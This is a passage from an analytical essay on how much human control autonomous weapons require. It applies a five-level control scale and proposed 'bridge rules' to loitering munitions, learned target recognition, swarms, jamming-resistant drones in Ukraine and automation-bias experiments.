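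The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would probably be excessive. An army that certified a box and then sent its surveillance drones elsewhere might never learn anything that obliged it to stop. Its ignorance would be a weak defence, because it must also do everything feasible to verify its targets, but a court might find it hard to decide afterwards how much surveillance was feasible. It would be simpler to make continued surveillance a condition of the certificate.

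A certificate should then lapse at a fixed time, chosen from the expected rate of entry, and earlier if something happens that undermines the forecast. The GGE's draft limits on area and duration point the same way, but a time limit alone would not catch the following:

- The sensors detect a civilian, or an object that nobody can identify.
- The attacker loses its view of the area or of the routes into it.
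- Enemy autonomous systems arrive, or friendly forces move without reporting it.
- A strike leaves people wounded, shipwrecked or trying to surrender.

When the certificate lapses, control should return to L1 or L2 until someone has examined the area again. This is easy with a fixed sentry gun, because the operator can switch the mode and look through the camera. A munition that has lost its radio link can't return to L1, and if it needs no approval it will keep searching. Its certificate must therefore cover the longest time it could stay in the air, even if the commander expects it to find a target in the first ten minutes.

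## Classifying how the weapon behaves

Two weapons can attack the same radar in the same desert but need different levels of human control because one is harder to predict. Bridge rules account for this with "how properties", which describe the weapon's own sensors, software and movement. The 2021 version of the proposal names three that raise concern: loitering, learned decision-making and swarming. Each should "in principle" push the required control toward L1 or L2.

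Since the default is already L1 or L2, these properties make a difference only where an exception would otherwise allow L3 or L4. The proposal does not specify how much weight each property carries, or whether one alone can cancel an exception. This matters for a missile defence that uses learned software to recognise its targets. The learned software is a reason to require L1, but requiring L1 would rule out the defence altogether. States would probably have to keep L4 and ask for more testing or a shorter list of targets.

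### Loitering

While a weapon searches, the information behind the order to launch it goes out of date. The Harpy NG munition can search for up to nine hours and dives on the source of any radar signal that meets its programmed criteria. Someone who knows this simple rule can predict how the munition will respond to a given signal, but not which radar will switch on, when, or what will be next to it.

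Suppose planners have seen a truck-mounted radar in an empty field, and the truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour. If a shell lands one minute after the order, the truck has moved at most about 670 metres, so it is somewhere in a circle of 1.4 square kilometres. If a munition strikes after half an hour, the truck may be 20 kilometres away, and the circle covers nearly 1,260 square kilometres. That is 900 times the area, because the area grows with the square of the delay. After a few hours the truck could be anywhere in Harpy's search area, so the order to launch in effect permits a strike anywhere in that area where a radar can park.

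Planners could exclude every school and hospital on the map. This would protect those buildings, but not a bus carrying children or a clinic recently set up in a barn. Harpy's sensors are little help either, because they detect radar signals, which a bus does not emit.

People can supervise a weapon's search even when it is long. CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a demonstration of the American V-BAT reconnaissance drone. Ukrainian forces flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. Drones of this kind can stay up for eight to ten hours, about as long as Harpy, but people still choose what to fire at. The extra hours can improve control, since an observer can wait for a bus to leave the target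 area.

The time since a human last saw the target and could still stop the attack is therefore a better measure than time in the air. It still needs adjusting for whether the target can move. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone has flown for hours to reach targets more than 1,250 kilometres away, but the delay matters less when the target is a fixed site such as an oil refinery.

There is no natural point at which a wait becomes loitering. A few seconds may be too long if the target is a soldier who might surrender, while an hour may be acceptable for a submarine in an empty sea. One way to set a limit is to use the rate at which civilians enter the area, as in the earlier calculation. Any figure that states agree on will be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but it is much easier to check compliance with a number than with a rule that only says "loitering".

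### Learned decision-making

Engineers train a neural network to recognise targets by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will do with a scene unlike any it was trained on. Its errors can be very strange because machines and people perceive things differently, which AI researchers call a "semantic gap".

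Adversarial testing deliberately looks for such errors. A tester takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and changes it in small steps, keeping the changes that make a wrong answer more likely, until the network mislabels it. Researchers used this method to make a network label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich, with changes too small for a person to notice. Ordinary testing would almost never come across that altered picture.

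A physical object can also fool a network, which matters because an enemy cannot edit the pixels inside a drone's camera. The turtle that a network took for a rifle was a solid object with a specially patterned shell. Making such an object is easier for someone who has a copy of the network, and wreckage may supply one. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer from a crashed Russian drone, with its object-recognition code still readable. Ukrainian developers encrypt their own software to make copying harder.

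These tests show that bizarre errors exist, but not how often they happen in combat. The evidence from Ukraine is about more ordinary failures. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition works well in controlled settings, but fog, snow, darkness, dense streets and inflatable tanks make it less precise in real fighting. The report also claims that such software can detect decoys that fool people. Both may be true of different decoys, but much of the evidence comes from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Even a correct label may not be enough, because a system such as Ukraine's ZIR, which can recognise infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, cannot establish who is inside a minivan just by recognising the vehicle.

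A fixed, tested classifier is easier to predict than one that learns in the field. It produces the same output for the same image, so test results remain useful as long as the battlefield resembles the test conditions. If the software keeps learning, the weapon used in an attack differs somewhat from the one testers approved. The GGE has separate wording on real-time learning.

Ukrainian practice falls between the two. Engineers retrain their models frequently on new combat data because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. The software may stay the same throughout a flight and still differ from last month's version. The updates keep it from getting worse as the enemy adapts, but they also mean the old test results no longer quite apply. A cautious rule would treat each retrained version as untested and keep it at L1 or L2 until it had passed the same tests as its predecessor.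 This would slow down retraining, which both armies have reason to do quickly.

The rule should also consider what the learned component does. A guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses a neural network to refine the outline of a truck that the pilot has already picked. An error in that step may make the drone miss or drift onto a neighboring vehicle, which is less worrying than an error in software that searches a town for trucks.

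### Swarming

In a swarm, each drone reacts to the others as well as to its surroundings, so the group may do something that nobody would expect from studying one drone. If five drones attack a column of four tanks, and each follows the sensible rule of skipping any target another has claimed, four will claim a tank each and the fifth will look for the next best match, which might be a tractor. A test with four drones would not reveal this problem. If the drones also share what they detect, one false detection can mislead all five.

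Testing gets harder quickly as a group of drones grows. A group of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs whose members can affect each other, which is 28 pairs for eight drones and 19,900 for two hundred. The order in which the drones act may matter too.

So far the worry rests more on this kind of reasoning than on recorded swarm failures in combat. CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine in 2025. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, still describes swarming there as experimental. Units using software from the company Swarmer typically fly three to eight drones at once. The software turns goals set by people into tactical actions, and Swarmer trained it on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, so it combines swarming with learning. Soldiers at the front remain cautious because communications are unreliable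 and networks become saturated.

Drone swarms can require different levels of control, depending on what the drones do without an operator. If an operator has assigned the targets and the drones coordinate only their routes and timing, they resemble the salvo against a line of tanks that the proposal places at L1. Their behavior becomes much harder to predict once they redistribute targets among themselves or look for new ones.

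Requiring L1 or L2 would remove part of the reason for having a swarm. Ukraine has the smaller army, and according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, it hopes autonomy will reduce how many decisions each operator has to make, so that one person might run many systems. An operator who had to choose every target would be spared only the flying, which would still be useful because small attack drones are hard to fly.

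### When jamming cuts the link

More human control usually requires more communication with the weapon, which jamming can block. Without a radio link, a weapon at L3 has to hold its fire, and a weapon at L4 that continues its attack is in practice at L5. A rule that requires approval or the chance to veto up to the last moment therefore forbids attacking without a link, and a government could object that this lets an enemy prevent its weapons from attacking by jamming them.

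Amoroso and Tamburrini addressed part of this problem in 2020. They accepted that limited bandwidth could make L1 and L2 impractical for some missions, and suggested L3, which needs less data, for planned targets and for fully structured surroundings. An operator might then receive one image and reply yes or no, instead of steering a camera or comparing several candidates. But an operator can't check a target well from a single poor image, and the suggestion does not help when no data gets through.

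One way to keep control of a drone despite jamming is to connect it to the operator by cable. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them instead of relying on radio signals, although the length of the fibre limits their range.

The more common solution is to have the operator choose the target before the link fails. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that pilots can hand over control for the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming or terrain often cuts the connection. VGI-9, one of the most widely used of these systems according to CSIS, works as follows:

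1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission to activate the targeting function, then flies the drone toward the target area.
2. If jamming disrupts the signal on the way, the pilot can lock the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
3. The pilot searches for a target on the video feed, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock.
4. The drone steers itself to the selected point. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works, but the drone does not need them.

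Recognition software can often lock on to a target before the drone comes within range of local jammers, because it works at about one kilometre on average in combat and the jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. The lock also helps when a drone loses its connection for other reasons. The Hornet attack drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that a steep dive can break that connection.

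Such drones exist, and soldiers value them. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) quotes a pilot who had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away as saying that "without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, intercepted by the Russians, from a drone that kept its lock after losing the signal. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of such guidance to 2025 on short-range quadcopters and 2026 on fixed-wing drones. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the developers of the Tyuvik drone say it strikes on its own after operators have determined the target.

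CSIS interviewees said autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These are estimates by users and makers rather than trial results. If they are even roughly right, there is also a humanitarian argument for the lock, because a jammed drone still comes down somewhere with its explosives.

### The level of a drone that finishes alone

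A drone that completes an attack on a vehicle its operator has found and marked belongs at L1. The operator selected the target and started the attack, and the software only steers, as in a homing missile. Once the link is lost, the operator can no more call off the attack than recall an artillery shell. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, the last 300 metres take about 11 seconds, compared with up to nine hours for Harpy. The strict default therefore already permits this response to jamming without an exception.

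The level changes if the software does more of the selecting:

| What the drone does before or after the link fails | Level |
|---|---|
| Completes an attack on a vehicle the operator found and marked | L1 |
| Marks several vehicles and attacks the one the operator chooses | L2 |
| Marks one vehicle and attacks it after the operator approves | L3 |
| Loses the marked vehicle and attacks a similar one instead | L5 for the second vehicle |
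| Flies to an area and attacks whatever matches its target list | L5 |

The first three may look the same to an observer, since each ends with somebody pressing a button. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes an interceptor whose operator visually confirms a highlighted target, usually up to two kilometres away, and presses "Intercept". The interceptor is L1 if the operator found the target and L3 if the software did.

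In the fourth case, better software creates a risk. Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish simple trackers, which follow a patch of contrast and need no training, from systems trained to classify objects, which can stay locked on a target in cluttered surroundings. If smoke hides the truck, a simple tracker may lose it. A drone that can recognise trucks may find one again, but it might be a different truck. To keep such a drone at L1, designers would have to make it break off the attack when it could not confirm that it had found the original target.

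UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who says that if contact fails, the operator may first guide the drone to the target's area, after which it searches for the target by itself. He also warns that an error during a long solo flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Such a drone resembles a short-lived Harpy and is at L5 unless the search area and time are so limited that the operator clearly still chooses the target.

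Some long-range drones are hard to classify. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, June 2026) relays the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment from live video. The software is finding a target that humans chose if planners have picked out one particular launcher, but it is choosing the target itself if it may attack any launcher at the base.

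Fielded Ukrainian systems seem to be mostly on the human side of this line. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes AI there as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", and a Ukrainian drone analyst says much the same in UNIAN's report. But that phrase covers both L1 and L3, so it does not show that operators find every target themselves.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the Ukrainian military and its investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. If so, the drone was operating at L5 in a city, which the proposal forbids. The claim comes from one side in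 the war, and the readable code that Katola describes would not be enough to confirm it. The code can show what kinds of object the software was able to look for, but investigators would need a record of the flight to establish whether an operator had already marked the petrol station.

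## Combining the classifications into rules and applying them to cases

A bridge rule requires a certain level of human control over a weapon if its use has certain what, where and how properties. These three groups of properties also suit other machines. Tamburrini and several colleagues used them to analyse surgical robots, as Amoroso and Tamburrini mention in a footnote.

The proposal gives one complete example of a rule. If a weapon's only function is to defend against objects, and its user deploys it in a sufficiently structured scenario, human operators must supervise its selection of targets and be able to override its choices (L4).

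A treaty would need something longer. The example has no how property, so read literally it covers a gun whose engineers retrained its recognition software last week. It also leaves "sufficiently structured" undefined. A fuller rule for a ship's gun, with invented numbers, might be:

- IF the gun can fire only at objects approaching the ship at more than 200 metres per second,
- AND the ship is at least 20 kilometres from any port or civilian air route,
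- AND the gun runs the same software that passed its last test,
- THEN a trained operator must supervise it and be able to stop it at any time (L4).

An inspector could check every line of this rule, but it will get some cases wrong. It would exclude a slow attack drone, even though the drone, like a missile, has no one aboard, and it would cover a fast friendly jet that happened to be on a matching course.

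### Rules and standards

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase in the GGE's drafts, is what lawyers call a standard. A standard states an aim and leaves people to work out what it requires in each case, whereas a rule gives the answer for a whole type of case in advance. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, compares a police officer who may fine people for driving faster than 55 miles an hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". The first officer only has to measure speed, while the second has to judge whether the driving is safe, and drivers can't be sure beforehand what she will decide.

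In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content is set before people act, from a standard, whose content is set afterwards, when somebody applies it to what they did. Rules therefore usually cost more to write. Standards cost more to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for whoever judges the decision later. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

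On this analysis, a bridge rule is worth negotiating for weapons that many armed forces use often and in similar ways. States might need years to agree on a rule for missile defence, but afterwards thousands of operators could train on it and engineers could build it into the guns. An inspector could check how far a ship was from port instead of judging whether its crew's control was "appropriate". For a rare weapon or an unusual mission, the negotiations would probably take more effort than the rule was worth, and states would have to rely on the default of L1 or L2.

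The disadvantage of rules is that they fit their purposes imperfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds onto it. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Schauer does not think anyone can remove this defect and still have a rule. He defines a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong result. If they may set it aside whenever it conflicts with its purpose, only the purpose binds them.

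An exception for missile defence would be too wide if it permitted L4 while a rescue helicopter was working nearby. An exception can also be too narrow, as in the earlier case of the commander who has to stop tanks near a village but may not use munitions that would kill fewer villagers than her artillery. Bridge rules set a minimum, so a careful commander can make up for an exception that is too wide by exercising more control than it requires, but she can't make up for one that is too narrow without breaking the treaty.

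More detailed rules fit their purpose better, but Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard, since either can be simple or complex. Each condition that states add to a bridge rule brings it closer to its purpose but also gives the operator one more thing to check.

Schauer thinks people often overstate how far certainty and predictability justify rules. He is more interested in how rules allocate power. American police may not conduct electronic surveillance without a court order, except in certain emergencies involving national security or organised crime. Even if an officer had good reason to think that surveillance would prevent serious crimes in some other case, Schauer would be reluctant to let the officer add an exception, because somebody else has the authority to revise the list. The commander near the village is in much the same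 position. A standard would let her or her government decide how much control was appropriate, whereas states decide on a closed list of exceptions together. This is probably the main attraction of bridge rules for people who distrust the armies concerned, and those armies' main objection to them.

Another objection is that lists go out of date. In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, Miracchi prefers general criteria partly because they would still apply as the technology changed. The strict default partly answers this objection, because a new kind of weapon falls under L1 or L2 until states decide otherwise. The default does not help if an old weapon changes but still fits the wording of its exception, like the ship's gun with retrained software.

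The choice between rules and standards may also matter less over time. Schauer discusses two American provisions against insider trading. One sets exact limits, such as six months and 10 per cent, and the other forbids any "device or artifice to defraud". If judges keep making the exact provision more flexible and adding rules to the vague one, the two could end up much alike, though Schauer hopes they do not. Such convergence seems less likely with weapons, because courts rarely hear such cases and armies keep most of their practice secret, which leaves little basis for developing a vague standard into rules.

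### The five observations as a procedure

Apart from their example, the two authors did not draft the exceptions. They made five observations for the states that would draft them, in cautious language: L4 "might be deemed" acceptable for some weapons, and L3 "may" be enough for others. If states adopted all five as they stand, an officer could find the required level by asking these questions in order:

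1. Does the weapon loiter, rely on learned decision-making or swarm? If so, L1 or L2 applies.
2. If not, is its only function to defend against unoccupied objects, and are the surroundings structured? If so, L4 is enough.
3. If not, did humans choose this particular target during planning? If so, L3 is enough.
4. If not, is the target a person or an occupied object, in fully structured surroundings? If so, L3 is enough.
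5. If not, L1 or L2 applies.

This procedure is more definite than the text it is based on. The text lists the how properties fourth and does not explain how much weight they carry. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted states to treat these properties "always" as a "compelling factor" in favour of more control, but the 2021 version says only "in principle". The procedure asks about them first, which is the strictest reading, because a single how property then cancels every exception. The order of the second and third questions also matters, because a planned attack that is purely defensive qualifies for both L4 and L3. The procedure gives it L4, since it would be strange to require more control over a defence because humans had also planned it.

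The procedure never yields L5. The one exception made for L5 covers a weapon confined to a very small area and a very short time. It relies on tracing the choice of target back to a human, so it affects the level at which the weapon operates. An officer has to determine that level separately, by looking at who selects the target and who engages it. The use is permissible if the weapon gives humans at least as much control as the procedure requires.

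### How many combinations the exceptions cover

Counting the combinations of features shows whether the observations leave anything out. The procedure uses seven yes/no features: whether the weapon is purely defensive, whether the attack is planned, whether the target is a person or an occupied object, whether the surroundings are structured, and whether the weapon loiters, learns or swarms. These give 2⁷, or 128, combinations. The table shows the required level of human control for each kind of attack, with the number of combinations in brackets.

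| Attack | Structured surroundings | Other surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| By a weapon that loiters, learns or swarms | L1 or L2 (56) | L1 or L2 (56) |
| Planned, purely defensive, on unoccupied objects | L4 (1) | L3 (1) |
| Any other planned attack | L3 (3) | L3 (3) |
| Unplanned, purely defensive, on unoccupied objects | L4 (1) | L1 or L2 (1) |
| Unplanned, offensive, on unoccupied objects | L1 or L2 (1) | L1 or L2 (1) |
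| Unplanned, on people or occupied objects | L3 (2) | L1 or L2 (2) |

The three "how" properties can be present or absent in eight ways, and an exception is possible only when all three are absent. This leaves 16 of the 128 combinations, and the observations allow milder control in 11 of them, two at L4 and nine at L3. Every combination gets an answer, but 117 of the 128 answers come from the default. Without it, the observations would not determine the required control for most uses.

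The figure of 11 depends on how one reads the observations:

| Reading | Combinations open to L3 or L4 |
|---|---|
| As above | 11 |
| One how property is tolerable, and two or more restore the default | 44 |
| How properties never restore the default | 88 |
| L4 does not require structured surroundings | 12 |
| Planned attacks on people or occupied objects also require structured surroundings | 9 |

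The last two readings barely change the figure, but the weight given to the "how" properties can raise it to 44 or 88. The authors are vaguest about this weight.

Eleven of the 128 combinations qualify, about 9 per cent, but the share of attacks that would qualify may differ because some combinations occur far more often than others. A planned defence against an incoming missile hardly ever occurs, while one common type of missile defence may account for thousands of engagements. The count also simplifies the proposal by treating "sufficiently" and "fully" structured surroundings as the same and by putting a soldier on foot in the same category as a crewed tank.

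### The empty truck in the desert

The fifth row of the table contains the oddity noted earlier. If an enemy truck appears in an empty desert, an attacker must select it at L1 or L2 when nobody is in it, but may use L3 when somebody is.

This was almost certainly unintended. The body of the 2019 paper requires L3 "as a minimum" for attacks on people and occupied objects in structured surroundings, in order to rule out L4 against people even in a desert. In 2021 the wording became that one "may allow" L3 for such attacks, which turned the minimum into a permission that mentions only those attacks. The summary of the 2019 paper fits this explanation, because it allows L3 for unplanned attacks in structured surroundings whatever the target.

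There seems to be no good reason to treat empty trucks more strictly than occupied ones. Making an operator find an empty truck does little harm because the target is seldom urgent, but this is also true of many occupied trucks. Extending the exception to any target in fully structured surroundings would fix this and raise the count from 11 to 12.

The wording error also undermines the precaution of presuming that a vehicle is occupied. This presumption should make attackers more careful, but in the desert it would lower the required control from L2 to L3.

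### Five weapons

The table applies the procedure to five weapons, two of them in two different uses. The last column gives the level at which the weapon actually operates.

| Weapon and use | Question that decides | Required level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles, open sea | 2 | L4 | L4 |
| The same gun near a port | 5 | L1 or L2 | L4 |
| Harpy | 1 | L1 or L2 | L5 |
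| Border sentry that needs a human command to fire | 4, if the strip is fully structured | L3, otherwise L1 or L2 | L3 |
| Brimstone with laser designation, unplanned target | 5, or 4 in an empty desert | L1 or L2, or L3 in an empty desert | L1 |
| Brimstone searching a kill box | 5, or 4 in an empty desert | L1 or L2, or L3 in an empty desert | L5 |
| Salvo against one identified tank column | 1, if coordination counts as swarming | L1 or L2 | L1 |

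A Phalanx-type gun on a ship in the open sea is an easy case if its software is conventional and its crew use it only against missiles. If they may also fire it at small boats, its function is no longer purely anti-materiel, because boats have people in them.

Two careful officers could classify the surroundings near a port differently. One might call them structured after seeing nothing in the seaward sector the gun covers. The other might call them unstructured because of the ferries, the helicopters and the flats behind the quay, where missed shots might land. If the second officer is right, the crew must choose each target themselves. If the radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, they have 20 seconds to choose and fire before it hits the ship, or perhaps the port. This exception looks too narrow. States could improve it by defining the surroundings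 separately for each firing arc, so that the gun could operate at L4 toward the sea but not toward the town.

**Harpy.** This radar-hunting munition loiters, so the first question gives L1 or L2, but it operates at L5. An officer could claim that it defends the aircraft behind it, that the radar is unoccupied, that the desert is empty, and even that a short search is not loitering. Harpy would still break the rules, because those claims would allow L4 at most, which requires somebody who can stop the attack, and nobody can stop Harpy after launch. To comply, its owner would have to change the weapon, for instance by adding a radio link that let an operator choose among the radars it had detected.

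The sentry gun on the Korean border is defensive, but it targets people, so it cannot qualify for L4. The 2019 paper was less clear. It allowed L4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions", which might well describe a sentry gun, but elsewhere it required at least L3 against people. Adding "anti-materiel" in 2021 removed the conflict.

The remaining dispute is about how to classify the place. An officer who regards the strip as closed to civilians will reach L3, which the gun meets when it waits for a human command. One who takes the defectors into account will reach L1 or L2, which the gun does not meet even then. A third might also reach L1 or L2, because engineers trained the software that recognises people.

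The stricter result is also hard to apply. L2 requires a choice among several targets, but a border alarm usually involves one intruder. With only one target listed, choosing it is the same as approving the program's suggestion, which is L3. For a lone figure at night, the only real alternative to L3 is L1, where a soldier searches the strip through the camera.

Since the change that the Royal Air Force requested for Afghanistan, the British **Brimstone** missile has had two modes, with different levels of human control. When an operator marks a vehicle with a laser, the missile is at L1 and satisfies any bridge rule. When it searches a kill box, nobody has chosen the individual vehicle.

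The missile's search mode clearly fails in an Afghan valley. The exception under the fourth question, which allows L3 in an empty desert, doesn't permit search mode there either, because L3 requires a human to approve the target before the attack, and in search mode nobody does.

The remaining argument is that the box is so small that the choice of target can be traced to the operator. In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, Miracchi draws on philosophy to distinguish between picking something out by description (*de dicto*), as in "whatever tank is in the box", and picking it out as a particular thing (*de re*), as in "that tank". If humans do not select the target on each occasion, they have chosen it only by description.

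The size of the box affects how much this difference matters. Suppose a pilot has just seen three tanks, draws a box 200 metres square around them and fires a missile that arrives ten seconds later. The targets that fit the description are almost the same as the particular tanks she saw. If she has only a report that there are tanks somewhere in a box 5 kilometres square, which is 625 times the area, the targets that fit the description may be quite different from the tanks in the report. The authors would not make an exception for either case. Some careful officers would accept the small box as L1, and "traceable" is too vague to show that they are wrong.

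If the coordination between the munitions in the salvo counts as swarming, the required level of human control is L1 or L2. The paper puts the salvo at L1 because the order names one particular line of tanks.

If all the tanks are lawful targets, it makes no moral difference which munition hits which tank. Someone applying the levels literally could object that each munition selects its own target at L5, because nobody told the third munition to hit the third tank, but the paper's argument is stronger. Roff and Moyes don't specify how close together the objects of a single attack must be or how long it may last, but they insist that a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order.

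The L1 verdict therefore depends on the column staying as the operator saw it. Suppose two of the eight tanks turn off into a village during the flight, and a civilian fuel truck pulls into the line. A munition that follows a tank into the village is attacking in surroundings the operator never considered. One that switches to the truck because its own tank has left the line is attacking whatever fits a description instead of a particular tank the operator saw. To keep the salvo at L1, designers would have to make the munitions abort in either situation.

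### When careful users disagree

The Harpy case shows that people can disagree about several features and still reach the same level. The combinations without how properties indicate how often a disagreement about one feature matters. For each feature there are eight pairs of combinations that differ only in that feature. The required level changes in:

- five of the eight pairs, if the dispute is about whether the attack is planned
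- four, if it is about whether the surroundings are structured
- three, if it is about whether the target is a person or occupied
- two, if it is about whether the weapon is purely defensive.

A dispute about whether the weapon has a how property, such as loitering, learning or swarming, is more serious. If the weapon has no other how property, the answer changes the required level in 11 of 16 cases. States that want officers to reach the same results would benefit from defining these terms first. The label "defensive" affects the level in few combinations, but one of them is unplanned defence against missiles, where the requirement moves from L4 to L1 or L2 without that label.

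One remedy is to take the stricter result whenever two officers disagree. This suits the border sentry, where the possible mistake is killing someone who wants to surrender and there is usually time to look. It works badly for the gun near the port, because stricter control may leave the ship undefended. The rule also gets stricter as more reviewers take part. If each of five reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly classifying a suitable place as unstructured, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Officers would also have to compare the final levels rather than the answers to each question, because a cautious answer to one question can produce a milder level, as with the truck in the desert.

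Requiring written reasons would reveal disagreements but not settle them. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states might have to tell the other parties which weapons they want to use with less human control than the default requires, and why they think an exception applies. For the gun near the port, the two officers' reasons would show that one had considered only the firing arc and the other the whole harbour, and the states could then decide which area the rule should cover. Nobody can write reasons in the 20 seconds before a missile strikes, so a navy would have to prepare them in advance for each type of gun and each port. After the first few ports, its lawyers might reuse the same reasons without assessing each new port.

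Numerical thresholds settle more disputes in advance. States could decide that a weapon loiters if it searches for more than ten minutes, but an army could then cover the same road for 54 minutes by launching six munitions one after another, each searching for nine minutes. To prevent this, the threshold would need to limit the total search time that one order authorises.

Thresholds also turn some disagreements into disagreements about measurements. Suppose the chance that a civilian vehicle enters the area during the mission must stay below 7 per cent. For a mission of one hour, an officer who expects 0.05 entries an hour calculates a chance of about 5 per cent and goes ahead. A colleague who expects 0.1 gets nearly 10 per cent and refuses. Both estimates could be reasonable after a few days of surveillance. This helps because the officers know what they disagree about, and more surveillance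 could show whose estimate is closer.

Roff and Moyes thought it "may be difficult in detailed terms" to specify how much predictability, reliability, transparency, information, scope for timely intervention and accountability is sufficient. The 2021 version of the proposal presents this slightly differently, as a doubt about specifying the level of control for each use. The five-level scale avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on who selects and who engages the target. The bridge rules still raise it, because their conditions require somebody to decide how much structure is enough.

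They described drawing lines as a political choice more than a technical one, and thought that people could still assess categories of technology against these considerations. On that view, states could agree to limit a kill box to one hectare and thirty seconds without having to discover the correct limits, knowing that a state whose missile needs two hectares could reasonably object.

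## Checking that the assigned control is exercised

A rule can require L3 for a weapon, but the operator may then approve every target the program proposes. The records will show a human decision before each attack, even though the program would have made the same attacks alone. The same is true at L4 if the supervisor never uses the veto. Both arrangements satisfy the table of levels, but nobody catches the program's mistakes.

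The political theorist Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can control AI-enabled weapons in a morally adequate way at all. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme that gives a vehicle's crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, which would be L2. She argues that operators of such systems tend to accept the machine's output, can't follow how it was produced and have too little time to think. If she is right, the speed and opacity of the software matter more than the level of control. But in experiments so far, the share of cases in which people deferred to a machine has ranged from under a tenth to more than half.

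### Why a veto is more exposed than a choice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the aid gave no warning. An operator at L3 who approves a system's mistaken recommendation to attack a bus commits an error of commission. At L4, the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it.

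Letting an attack continue is also easier for a supervisor to live with than stopping it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A supervisor who wrongly stops an attack has made a visible mistake, but one who lets a wrong attack continue can regard the mistake as the machine's. At L2, the program lists several targets, so the operator needs their own reason to pick one, unless they simply take the top one.

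### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an algorithm or a human analyst, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

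According to the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after seeing the algorithm's opinion. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure how often people relied on the algorithm, not how often they made mistakes.

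In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the algorithm's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all the rounds analysed, including those with correct advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the model's estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

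The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is hard to interpret because the 516 rounds analysed for the cadets are about as many as they would have had with an algorithm advising them, including rounds in which it agreed with them. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which cadets were right from the start and kept their answer.

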